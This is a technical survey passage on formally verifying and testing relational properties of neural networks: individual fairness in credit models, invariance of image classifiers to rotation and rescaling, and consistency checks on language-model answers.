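Urban and colleagues also tested whether fair data produce fair networks. They took the largest group in the German Credit data and copied each person's record once for each of the other values of the age attribute, so that people who differed only in age had the same label. They then trained eight networks, each with four layers of five units. For loans above €1,000, the median network still had age bias in 6.7% of the input space. When the researchers deliberately added bias against older applicants to the data, the figure rose to 23.4%. Removing bias from the data reduced the networks' bias but did not eliminate it, because the data leave most of the input space empty and training determines how the networks behave there.

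Such checks would still be needed if the protected attribute were deleted. Urban and colleagues point out that proxies such as postcodes remain, and a verifier can treat the postcode itself as the sensitive feature. A lender may also want age to count for some applicants but not others, in which case the network needs the attribute and someone has to check where it has an effect.

### A verifier combined with a training penalty

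In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) check attribute-change fairness and a stricter version in which the two individuals compared may also differ slightly in numerical features. They join two copies of the network into a product network and give it to a complete verifier. Their networks have two hidden layers with 20 or 30 neurons each.

Some methods divide the input space by its categorical features, with one part for each combination of values, and report the share of parts that contain no counterexample pair. A single counterexample pair makes a part fail, so a network with a low share may still treat most people fairly.

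To raise the share, they add a penalty during training. Ideally, the penalty would be the largest difference in output between any two similar people. That is hard to calculate, so they use an upper bound on the difference between any two people in the domain, similar or not. They prove that a network is fair if this bound reaches zero, but such a network gives everybody the same output and is therefore useless. In practice, they give the penalty a small weight, and any guarantee comes from running the verifier after training.

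For attribute-change fairness, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Parts proved fair without penalty | Parts proved fair with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 2% | 98% |
| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 15% | 93% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34% | 70% |

The improvement reduced accuracy by two to three percentage points. A person in one of the unproved parts has no guarantee, whereas *SMiLE* guarantees the property for every input.

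The stricter version gave 100% on Adult with almost the same accuracy, 82.3%. But a network that passes in every part cannot use numerical features at all within a category, because of the chain problem, unless the gaps between their values are larger than the tolerance. On German Credit, a heavier penalty raised the proved share to 100% but reduced accuracy to 66.3%, which is lower than the 70% or so achieved by calling every borrower a good risk.

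Khedr and Shoukry also compared global proofs with local ones, which cover only inputs near people in the dataset. With a tolerance of 0.03 on features scaled from 0 to 1, every local check on Adult passed, but only 66% of the parts passed the global check. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the global share was only 7% with a tolerance of 0.02. A smaller tolerance is easier to satisfy, so the share should have been at least 66% for the same network.

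### Training against the worst similar person

Another way to train for fairness is to use the worst-treated similar person in place of each person in the data. SenSR, which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun published in 2020, takes this approach. Khedr and Shoukry built a version of it as an alternative to their global penalty. For each training example with features x and correct label y, their penalty is

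the largest loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ similar to x

where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. If Eva is labelled a good risk and the network gives its lowest score to a similar man, training raises his score. Searching for the worst person, as in ordinary adversarial training, can miss them, so Khedr and Shoukry use an upper bound on the loss instead.

This penalty protects only people close to the training data. Even so, on Law School it led to more proved parts than the global penalty (86% against 70%) and higher accuracy. On German Credit it led to fewer proved parts and lower accuracy.

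LCIFR (Ruoss et al., 2020) splits the network into an encoder and a classifier. The encoder turns each person's file into a list of numbers, called a representation, and is trained to give similar people nearby representations. The classifier decides using only the representation. If everyone similar to Eva lands within some distance of her representation, and a verifier proves that the decision stays the same within that distance, then they all get the same decision as Eva. This turns fairness into local robustness around one known person, which avoids the chain problem but guarantees nothing for people when the region around their representation fails the check.

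A third option is to repair a finished network, the subject of *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### Starting fair and staying fair

Zhang and Sun's 2025 method starts with a fair network and tries to keep it fair at every training step. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same output, but it can hardly learn, so they use tiny random weights and then use Fairify to prove the starting network fair. Fairify succeeded on all six datasets, taking 2 to 38 minutes each, whereas it had proved none of 25 fully trained networks fair. Untrained networks are probably easier to prove fair because they give nearly everyone the same decision. On Adult, the starting network was right for 75% of people, about as often as if it had predicted a low income for everybody.

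The training steps use randomised response, a method that Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Respondents sometimes give a random answer, so nobody can tell whether a particular answer is true. Zhang and Sun apply it to the protected attribute. Each time the algorithm uses a training example, it keeps the true value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise substitutes another value at random. Here k is the number of possible values, and γ controls how much of the truth survives. With two values and γ = 0, p is 1/2, so the attribute is pure noise. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the examples marked "male" and those marked "female" push the weights that could introduce bias in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel on average. Those weights should then stay where they are while the rest of the network learns from the other features.

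The weak point of Zhang and Sun's argument is that it supports fairness only on average. Their proof that a step preserves fairness assumes the step is small enough for a linear approximation. In their main theorem, they claim only that the updated network is "expected to be" fair, because the pushes depend on random draws. They state in a later proposition that the trained network is "guaranteed" to be fair, but this does not follow.

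For example, let the score be w · income + v · m, where m is 1 for men and −1 for women. If v starts at zero, m has no effect and the network is fair at first. Suppose each example in a batch of 64, the size Zhang and Sun used, raises or lowers v by the same amount with equal probability. The changes cancel exactly in only about 10% of batches. After any other batch, v is slightly above or below zero, and a man and a woman with the same income get different decisions if that income is close to the cut-off. More random draws bring v closer to zero but do not reliably make it zero.

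Zhang and Sun did not run a verifier on the trained networks. They tested them on held-out people, flipping the protected attribute for each one:

| Dataset and attribute | Decisions that changed: ordinary / LCIFR / Zhang and Sun | Accuracy: ordinary / LCIFR / Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 3.6% / 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 83.1% / 83.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 15.8% / 0.1% / 0% | 89.0% / 88.5% / 88.5% |
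| COMPAS, race | 9.9% / 0% / 0% | 72.5% / 66.4% / 67.8% |
| Health insurance, gender | 35.9% / 0.9% / 0% | 80.7% / 80.9% / 80.7% |
| Law School, gender | 74.4% / 48.9% / 0% | 84.4% / 84.4% / 84.4% |

With their method, no decision changed in these tests or in four others on Adult and German Credit. Across all nine tests, the method reduced average accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, mostly because of COMPAS. On Law School, three networks with the same accuracy differ greatly in how often gender changes the decision, so accuracy does not measure this kind of unfairness.

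Training with the method for a hundred passes through the Adult data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters on the Adult data, and its accuracy was 84.9%.

These test results are good but don't prove individual fairness. The Adult test set has 6,512 people, and if gender still has a tiny effect, none of them may be close enough to the cut-off to reveal it. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of deleting the attribute, which Zhang and Sun's method would have to beat on accuracy to be worth using.

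### A verdict or a proportion?

A yes-or-no verdict is most useful when the answer is yes, because the proof then covers everybody in the domain. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the answer was no for all 32 networks. FairQuant proved a German Credit network fair for 99.8% of its domain and an Adult network fair for only 19%, a difference that a regulator could not see from the verdict alone. Reporting the proportion lets a regulator compare networks and set a minimum.

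The proportion depends on how likely each profile is. FairQuant and Libra by default treat all profiles in the domain as equally likely. On that basis, the hiring network is unfair to 20% of pairs. If nine out of ten applicants had an interview score of 3 or more, and the rest were spread evenly over the lower scores, the proportion would be 5%. If every applicant scored 1 or 2, it would be 50%.

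*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) weights each profile by how common it is, so implausible profiles have little effect on the result. Its measure adds two shares: the women the network accepts but would reject as men, and the men it accepts but would reject as women. For the hiring network with evenly spread applicants, these are 20% and 0%. Reporting the two shares separately would also show a regulator which group benefits.

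Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compared several training methods in 16 trials, and in five of them weighting changed which network had the lowest unfairness. However, calculating the weighted share requires dividing the input space into a grid. With 11 continuous features and ten intervals for each, the grid has 100 billion cells, so the calculation works only for networks with few continuous features.

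The weights are also estimates, and the people who apply next year may differ from those in the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes distributional individual fairness, which addresses this problem. The verifier bounds the probability of a violation for every population within a set distance of the observed one.

The most useful result for a regulator is therefore a proportion weighted by real applicants, together with a description of the affected group like the one Libra produces. An individual applicant learns little from either a proportion or a verdict of "unfair". Zhang and Sun calculate that even LCIFR's 99.1% on the health insurance data leaves 393 people whose decision depends on their recorded gender.

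The verifier in *NNV3* (September 2026) certifies fairness for one person at a time, so it can give applicants an answer about their own files. On the Adult data, it proved for 87–89% of the people tested that changing the sensitive attribute would not change the result, taking under 0.8 seconds for each person. If the attribute has only two values, a lender can get the same answer by running the network twice. A certificate is more useful when it also covers small changes in the other features, since no number of runs can check all of those. However, the share of people who get a certificate falls as the permitted changes grow.

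## When should a rotated or rescaled image get the same answer?

A picture of a milk can still shows a milk can after somebody turns it, but in a test that *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports, an image classifier mistook the turned can for a cocktail shaker. Rotation and rescaling are semantic transformations, which should leave the meaning of an input intact, as a paraphrase should for a sentence. Write T(x, θ) for the image x after a transformation of size θ, such as a rotation by θ degrees. Invariance up to a limit a is the requirement:

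for all x in D and all θ from −a to a: argmax f(T(x, θ)) = argmax f(x)

Researchers nearly always prove a narrower requirement, in which x is one labelled image x₀ of class c:

for all θ from −a to a: argmax f(T(x₀, θ)) = c

### What half a pixel does

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and after a rotation the old pixels no longer line up with the grid. Software therefore works backwards. For each position (i, j) in the new image, it calculates which point of the old image lands there, and takes the brightness at that point. For a rotation by θ, with positions measured from the centre, that point is

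(i · cos θ + j · sin θ, −i · sin θ + j · cos θ)

The point usually lies between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. The most common rule, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones.

Even a tiny movement can change an image's pixels a lot. For example, a strip of three pixels might have brightness 0, 1, 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the strip moves half a pixel to the right, each new pixel lies midway between two old ones and gets their average, so the strip becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5. Two of the three pixels have changed by 0.5, which is about sixteen times the change of 8/255 per pixel that local robustness tests on colour photographs often allow.

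Raising the allowance to 0.5 would not help. A grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. If a network were locally robust at this distance around a picture of a cat and around a picture of a dog, it would have to label the grey picture both "cat" and "dog".

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a large enough pixel distance may include all the transformed images, but it leaves out the constraints that define the transformation. When the strip 0, 1, 0 moves by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1, it becomes 0, 1 − s, s. The last two pixels always add up to 1, but limiting how much each pixel can change does not enforce this.

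### What the specification has to settle

The first step is to choose the range of the rotation angle θ, which depends on what the images show. A traffic sign with an arrow pointing left means something else after a quarter turn. For handwritten digits, the range has to stay below 90 degrees in either direction, because a 6 rotated 90 degrees one way looks like a 9 rotated 90 degrees the other way.

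The interpolation rule determines which images the requirement covers. If the software copied the nearest pixel instead of averaging, the moved strip would be 0, 1, 0 or 0, 0, 1, never 0, 0.5, 0.5. A proof for one rule doesn't apply to the other. Neither rule reproduces exactly what a tilted camera would record, because the software computes the new image from existing pixels instead of sampling the scene again.

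Rotating an image also leaves corners for which the original has no pixels. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) fills them with black by default, though its method also works with other fillings, such as repeating the border pixels. Black filling makes little difference to white digits on a black background, but in a square photograph, a ten-degree rotation leaves about 7% of the area to fill, and a 30-degree rotation about 15%. A network that reacts to black corners can then fail for a reason that would never arise with a real camera.

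If the specification combines several transformations, their order matters. Suppose a dot sits at the centre of the image. Shifting the image ten pixels right and then rotating it a quarter turn anticlockwise puts the dot ten pixels above the centre. In the opposite order, the dot ends up ten pixels to the right of the centre. Brightening the image after a rotation also brightens the black corners that the rotation leaves, but brightening it beforehand doesn't.

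Finally, the designer has to decide whether the output should stay fixed. A class label should, but a detector that draws a box around a pedestrian should move the box when the pedestrian moves. Shifts are easy to specify because the new box is the old one moved by the same amount. Rotation is harder if the detector draws only upright boxes. A ball and a square tile, each ten pixels wide, have the same box at first. After a turn of 45 degrees, the ball still fits its box, but the tile needs one about 14 pixels wide. The correct new box therefore depends on the object's shape, which the old box doesn't show. A designer can instead require a minimum overlap, but must specify how much.

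### Why a 6 would have to be a 9

The first formula in this section covers every image in D, which causes a problem when D includes the transformed images. Suppose the limit is 30 degrees, a common choice for digits. A rotated 6 is itself in D, so its class must stay the same after each further rotation, as in any chain of close inputs. After six 30-degree rotations in the same direction, the digit is upside down, slightly blurred by the repeated interpolation, and looks like a 9, but the network must still classify it as a 6.

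Shifts are worse. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide, so fourteen shifts of two pixels to the right push any digit out of the frame and leave a black image. A network that must keep its answer after every shift therefore has to give every image the same class as the black one.

The chain would stop if D contained only upright, centred images, because a turned 6 would be outside D and could not be the starting point for another turn. But nobody has a formula for "upright" or "car". In practice, people use a set of labelled photographs instead, which is why most geometric certificates use the second formula.

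That formula is much easier to solve than an ordinary local robustness query, which lets every pixel of the image vary. Here the image and its class are known, and the only unknown is θ, a single number. Like local robustness, the formula expresses a property of single runs, so it is not relational in the strict sense.

Each certificate covers only one image. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly over the whole range. If a network reaches 65% on 100 test images, the share among similar new images is probably between about 55% and 75%, but this is a statistical estimate and guarantees nothing for any particular new image. A verifier could also check each new image as it arrives and prove that the network's answer stays the same over the range, but it could not prove that the answer is right, because nobody has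 labelled the image.

### Lines around every pixel

If θ could take only a few values, we could run the network on the image rotated by each one and check whether the answer changes, as Pei and colleagues did in 2017. A continuous range contains infinitely many angles, so later methods enclose all the rotated images in a simpler set and pass that set through the network.

The simplest set gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a network detects a stroke in the strip by checking that the last two pixels add up to more than 0.5. As the strip moves by up to one pixel, each of the two ranges from 0 to 1, so the limits only show that the sum is between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove that it exceeds 0.5. If the verifier instead records that the pixels are 1 − s and s, where s is the shift, the s cancels and the sum is exactly 1.

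DeepG (Balunović and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to curves by enclosing each pixel's brightness between two straight lines that depend on θ. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into three steps. An invented pixel can illustrate them. Its brightness is 0.5 from 0 to 2 degrees, falls steadily to 0.4 at 3 degrees, and rises back to 0.5 at 4 degrees.

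DeepG first samples a few angles and finds the line below all the samples that has the smallest average gap to them. With samples at 0, 2 and 4 degrees, this line is flat at 0.5 and misses the dip.

Next, it calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change. Here the limit is 0.1 per degree.

DeepG then lowers the line far enough to guarantee that it lies below the curve. It divides the range into intervals, measures the gap between the line and the curve at each midpoint, and allows for the most that the gap could change between there and the interval's edge. With two-degree intervals, the worst midpoint is at 3 degrees, where the pixel is 0.1 below the line. The pixel could fall by another 0.1 within one degree, so the line drops by 0.2, to 0.3, which is sound but loose. With one-degree intervals, the worst midpoints are at 2.5 and 3.5 degrees, where the pixel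 is 0.05 below the line and could fall by another 0.05. The line then drops by only 0.1, to 0.4, which is exact.

Super-DeepG, the 2026 method by Cohen and colleagues, produces equally good lines with far less computation. The best line in the first step must touch at least one sample, since otherwise raising it slightly would reduce the gap. For each sample, the program uses a short formula to find the slope of the best line through it. It then keeps the best of these lines, so it no longer needs an optimisation solver. It also makes the correction in a single pass over equal intervals, and a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once.

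The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Transformation | Accuracy | Certified | Super-DeepG, per image | DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s | 211 s |
| MNIST | shift up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 1.34 s | 461 s |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s | 2,390 s |
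| CIFAR-10 | rescaling up to 1% | 79% | 75% | 0.20 s | 248 s |
| TinyImageNet | rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 s | does not scale |
| TinyImageNet | rescaling up to 2% | 59% | 36% | 4.34 s | does not scale |

For every MNIST digit that the network classified correctly before rotation, Super-DeepG proved that the classification stays correct at every permitted angle. On TinyImageNet, it could prove this for fewer than a third of the correctly classified images when five-degree rotations were allowed. Super-DeepG is incomplete, so the network may also be correct at every permitted angle on some of the remaining images, where the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it.

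Super-DeepG is faster than DeepG, but the speed-up is hard to quantify. Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor, which DeepG cannot use. Yang and colleagues earlier measured DeepG at 78 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, a thirtieth of its time in the table, for the same range of rotations and the same certified share of 65%.

### Better shapes or smaller pieces

Two straight lines, one below and one above, fit a strongly curved function badly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore places several lines below each pixel's curve and uses the highest one at each angle. It also places several above the curve and uses the lowest. On 50 MNIST images with rotations of up to ten degrees, using two lines on each side raised the certified share for a convolutional network from 20% to 48%. The extra lines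 also saved time on average, because the tighter bounds made the rest of the proof easier.

Part of the advantage over DeepG came from a more precise network verifier. On CIFAR-10 images under a combination of rotation and shearing (a slant, as in italic type), DeepG certified 54.2%. With the more precise verifier, Batten and colleagues certified 65.0% using ordinary straight lines and 66.0% using their piecewise lines, so the verifier accounted for 10.8 of the 11.8 percentage points gained.

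Instead of improving the shape, a verifier can divide the range. It can treat rotations from −30 to 30 degrees as 60 separate problems of one degree each, and within one degree most pixel curves are nearly straight. Cohen and colleagues compared the two strategies on MNIST. With pieces of six degrees, piecewise lines certified 91 of 100 images and Super-DeepG certified 86. With pieces of one degree, Super-DeepG certified 98 and took 0.40 seconds per image. The published time for the piecewise method is 28.3 seconds per image, measured on a different computer. Cutting the range more finely is the better strategy when each piece can be verified quickly.

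Durand and colleagues extended piecewise lines to the movement of a camera in three dimensions. When a camera moves sideways past a stop sign, the near edge of the sign grows more than the far edge, which no combination of rotation, rescaling and shearing within the picture can reproduce. For a flat object, the new horizontal position of a point (u, v) has the form

(a · u + b · v + c) / (g · u + h · v + k)

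and the vertical position has the same denominator. The division accounts for depth. It also complicates the proof, because the position can jump where the denominator reaches zero, and there is then no limit on how fast a pixel changes.

The method suits road markings, traffic signs and runways because they are flat. If the camera only rotates in place, the formula holds for any scene. Durand and colleagues report that networks from the VNN-COMP competition are systematically vulnerable to such changes of viewpoint, and that a classifier for runway images is also vulnerable. Cohen and colleagues also work towards runway detection for landing aircraft, but their method so far covers only classification. They name object detection, where the output must move with the input, as the next step.

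### Training a network for its verifier

Yang and colleagues' verifier uses only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel instead of precise lines, but it calculates these limits extremely fast. The interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image's size but not its content, so the program calculates them once and reuses them for every image.

This speed makes it possible to run the verifier at every training step. Each step picks a random angle and a narrow interval around it, then minimises

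κ · (loss at that angle) + (1 − κ) · (worst loss that the limits allow in the interval)

where κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. On all 10,000 MNIST test images, the resulting network had an accuracy of 99.1% and a certified accuracy of 94.2% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Certification took less than a thousandth of a second per image. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to ten degrees, the figures were 80.5%, 63.2% and about half a second.

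The fast verifier depends on geometric training. When Cohen and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 network without such training, it certified at most 23%, however finely they divided the range, whereas Super-DeepG certified 65%.

It now looks doubtful that geometric training is worthwhile on TinyImageNet. The table compares a network that Yang and colleagues trained for certification with one that had no geometric training and that Cohen and colleagues checked with Super-DeepG.

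| Transformation | With geometric training: accuracy, certified | Without: accuracy, certified |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 26.0%, 13.1% | 59%, 18% |
| Rescaling up to 2% | 26.1%, 15.2% | 59%, 36% |
| Shearing up to 2% | 27.3%, 18.7% | 59%, 48% |

The two networks have different architectures, and the figures on the right come from only 100 images, so the difference for rotation could be chance. The other two differences are too large to be chance. An accurate network with a precise verifier did better than a network made less accurate to suit a crude verifier.

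Certified training did help with steering. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict a steering angle from a road scene. The specification bounds the output instead of fixing it, and the verifier calculates the range of angles the network could return if the image were rotated by up to two degrees. For an ordinary network, the certified range was 180 degrees wide, which covers every possible angle. Certified training narrowed it to 5.4 degrees on average and reduced the mean error from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees. A simpler technique against overfitting reduced the error further, to 4.9 degrees, but left the certified range at 178 degrees.

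### Searching instead of bounding

Bounds propagated through every layer become loose in large networks. GeoRobust, the tool in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), instead uses only the network's outputs. For each setting of the transformation, it records the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the margin is positive at every setting, the image passes.

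The tool searches for the lowest margin by dividing the space of settings into boxes, running the network at the centre of each, and cutting the promising boxes into thirds. If there were a known limit on how fast the margin can change, the tool could derive a guarantee from the lowest value it finds. The number of rounds needed grows quickly with the number of parameters. Under the bound that Wang and colleagues prove, halving the remaining error takes about twice as many rounds when only rotation varies and about sixteen times as many when four parameters vary together.

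GeoRobust only estimates the true limit, however, using the steepest slope between its own samples. This estimate can be too low. The invented pixel has the value 0.5 at 0, 2 and 4 degrees, so samples at those angles give an estimated slope of zero and miss the dip at 3 degrees. The "verified" accuracy that Wang and colleagues report is therefore an estimate, although it agreed with an exhaustive grid of tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

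They examined 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and rescaling of up to 10%, all at once. Four of them illustrate the spread:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Still correct at the worst setting found | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT, large version | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
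| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second is the most certain result, because the search found a transformation that makes the network fail on each lost image. Even the best classifier lost a fifth of the images this way. The difference between the second and third columns consists of images for which the search found no failure but could not rule one out.

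Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust. This often holds within one family, but size is a poor guide across families, because Swin has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-101 and did much worse.

A search takes only a few seconds per image, even on ResNet-50 with four transformation parameters. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) have since applied a related search to larger ResNets, vision transformers and video classifiers in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*. They state conditions under which their method is sound. Outside those conditions, it could in theory wrongly approve a network, though they found no such case in a large set of benchmarks.

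### Taking a vote

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around the original network instead of analysing that network. The new classifier applies many random transformations to an image, runs the original network on each result, and returns the most frequent answer.

Brightness is the simplest example. Suppose the classifier repeatedly adds the same random amount, between −0.5 and 0.5, to every pixel, and labels 65% of the results "cat". If somebody had already brightened the picture by 0.1, the total change from the original would range from −0.4 to 0.6. Nine tenths of this range overlaps with the old one, so the share for "cat" can fall by at most 10 points, to 55%, and "cat" remains the majority label.

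This argument relies on two brightness changes adding up to a single one, which holds if no pixel reaches the limits of black or white. Two rotations don't combine exactly into one, because the software interpolates twice, so a certificate for rotations must also allow for the resulting error. The classifier can only estimate the 65% from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

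TSS, a smoothing method that Li and colleagues published in 2021, works with networks far too large for DeepG. Wang and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 63.6% for TSS on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 10.6% for DeepG. They also quote a time of about 20 minutes for TSS to analyse one ImageNet photograph. The classifier is still slow to use after certification, because it chooses each answer by a vote over many runs of the network. Yang and colleagues note that smoothing can require up to 10,000 runs for each image, which would rule it out for a car that has to react at once.

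### Symmetry by construction

None of these methods guarantees anything about images that nobody has checked. An architecture with built-in symmetry can. Take any network f and add up its scores for the four quarter turns of an image:

F(x) = f(x) + f(x turned by 90°) + f(x turned by 180°) + f(x turned by 270°)

Rotating the image x by 90 degrees only reorders the four terms, so the sum stays the same. Quarter turns of a square image move pixels exactly onto other pixels and need no interpolation. F therefore satisfies the relational requirement for every image and every quarter turn, and no verifier is needed to show this. For other angles, interpolation makes the symmetry approximate.

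A designer cannot use this construction for small rotations alone, because exact invariance to small turns would again force the network to treat a 6 like a 9. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) describes the general pattern using group theory. An image's orbit is the set of all images that rotation and rescaling can produce from it, and the orbits divide all images into equivalence classes. Full invariance is right only when every image in an orbit should get the same label. Moth species classification is a good example, since rotating a specimen doesn't change its species.

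That paper tests its own design, a spatial transformer, on moth and medical images. An extra network estimates how the object is positioned and straightens the picture before classification. The design was more robust than an ordinary classifier to rotated and rescaled copies of the images. But the estimate is learned and can be wrong, so the design doesn't guarantee the same answer, whereas adding up the four turns does.

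### Changes without a formula

Snow on a road and thirty years on a face also leave the meaning of a picture intact, but no short formula turns a clear road into a snowy one. One answer is to train a second network, a generator G, to make the change. It takes an image and a number or list of numbers δ that controls how strong the change is. The requirement becomes

for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: argmax f(G(x₀, δ)) = c

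A verifier can join the generator to the classifier and treat them as one network whose only unknown input is δ. However, a trained generator only approximates the intended relation, unlike Boetius and Leue's hand-built generator for pairs of applicants.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with small generators and classifiers. For shearing, the verifier certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images when δ could reach 0.1, but only 4 when it could reach 0.2. Each image had a 20-minute time limit, so some of the failures may be timeouts. A bound on δ is also harder to interpret than an angle of rotation, because the effect of δ depends on the generator's weights. After retraining, the same bound can cover different images.

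The certificate therefore depends on the generator. If the generator never produces heavy snow, the proof does not cover heavy snow. If it paints over the lettering on a stop sign, the network must give an answer that even a person could not. A generator that makes a face older may also turn it into someone else's, and a passport system should then change its answer. In the extreme case, a generator that ignores δ and returns the original image would let every correctly classified image pass.

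A designer can look for such faults with real pairs of pictures, such as the same road before and after snowfall, by checking whether some permitted δ turns the first picture into something close to the second. "Close" again needs a definition, and pixel distance is a poor one because half a pixel of camera movement between the two photographs would be enough to distort it.

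## Which relations can be checked in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and generates a continuation. A lender could give it a loan application in ordinary prose and ask whether to approve it, "yes" or "no". The answer should not depend on the applicant's name or on how the lender words the question, but these requirements are harder to state and check for text than for a table of numbers.

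Text can't change gradually, as the brightness of a pixel can. One extra word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the distance between two texts is a poor guide to whether they should get the same answer. No formula defines "same meaning", so somebody has to judge which prompts R should compare. Testing every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^100 possible 20-word prompts.

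The outputs vary as well. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore get "yes" in one run and "no" in the next, so a relation has to compare the distributions of answers:

for all prompts x and x′: if R(x, x′), then |P(yes | x) − P(yes | x′)| ≤ δ

An auditor often sees only the answers and has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs.

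### Is 70 against 62 a violation?

Suppose a lender's model approves an application in 70 of 100 runs, and in 62 of 100 when only the name is changed. If both versions had the same chance of approval, a gap of eight or more would still appear about a quarter of the time, so these runs don't show whether the name matters. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true gap if more runs produced the same proportions.

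| Runs per prompt | "Yes" answers | Gap in percentage points | Is there a gap? | Is it above 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 and 62 | −5 to 21 | undecided | undecided |
| 1,000 | 700 and 620 | 4 to 12 | yes | undecided |
| 10,000 | 7,000 and 6,200 | 7 to 9 | yes | yes |

The verdict therefore depends on δ and the number of runs. If δ is zero, almost any network will fail once the auditor collects enough runs, because two different prompts rarely produce exactly equal probabilities.

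Running each prompt only once is almost useless here. If the true chances are 70% and 62%, the two answers differ 45% of the time, but two runs of the first prompt also differ 42% of the time.

Many auditors avoid this noise by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. The model then picks the most probable text at each step, so the audit compares decisions instead of probabilities. It would miss the gap between the two applications above, because both would get "yes", while a much smaller gap, between 51% and 49%, would produce opposite decisions. Even at temperature zero, some commercial models occasionally give different answers to the same prompt.

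### Testing without the right answers

A software test normally compares a program's output with the correct one, but sometimes nobody knows the correct output. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits Chen with proposing metamorphic testing in the 1990s as a way around this problem. The method checks relations between several runs of a program. For example, because sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), a tester can check that a program gives the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3 without knowing the correct value. These relations, called metamorphic relations, are relational properties.

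*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. It has three types of test (described in *Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test edits an input and checks that the answer stays the same, while a directional expectation test checks that the answer changes in a certain way. For example, adding "the soup was cold" to a restaurant review should not make the predicted rating more positive. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

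*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) has since compiled 191 relations from the literature and run 36 of them in 561,297 tests on three models. Five relations are particularly common:

| Relation | Example of two prompts | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | one question in two wordings | the answers are the same |
| Reordered options | "A: Rome, B: Paris" and "A: Paris, B: Rome" | the model picks the same city, so the letter changes |
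| Changed name or pronoun | one application from Emily and from Lakisha | the chances of approval are nearly equal |
| Negation | "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" | the probabilities add up to 100% |
| Later deadline | "by the end of 2027?" and "by the end of 2028?" | the second probability is at least as high |

The deadline relation is monotonicity in the date. Anything that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028.

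### Finding errors in chess, forecasts and bail decisions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains how relations can expose mistakes that nobody could spot in a single answer. It uses rules of the form "if the inputs satisfy P, then the correct answers satisfy Q", which people can confirm without knowing the correct answers. If the inputs satisfy P but a model's answers break Q, at least one answer is wrong. For example, suppose a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning. The correct probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one forecast is off by ten percentage points or more, although we can't tell which.

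By contrast, opposite loan decisions for Emily and Lakisha break a rule about equal treatment, but neither decision need be wrong on its own.

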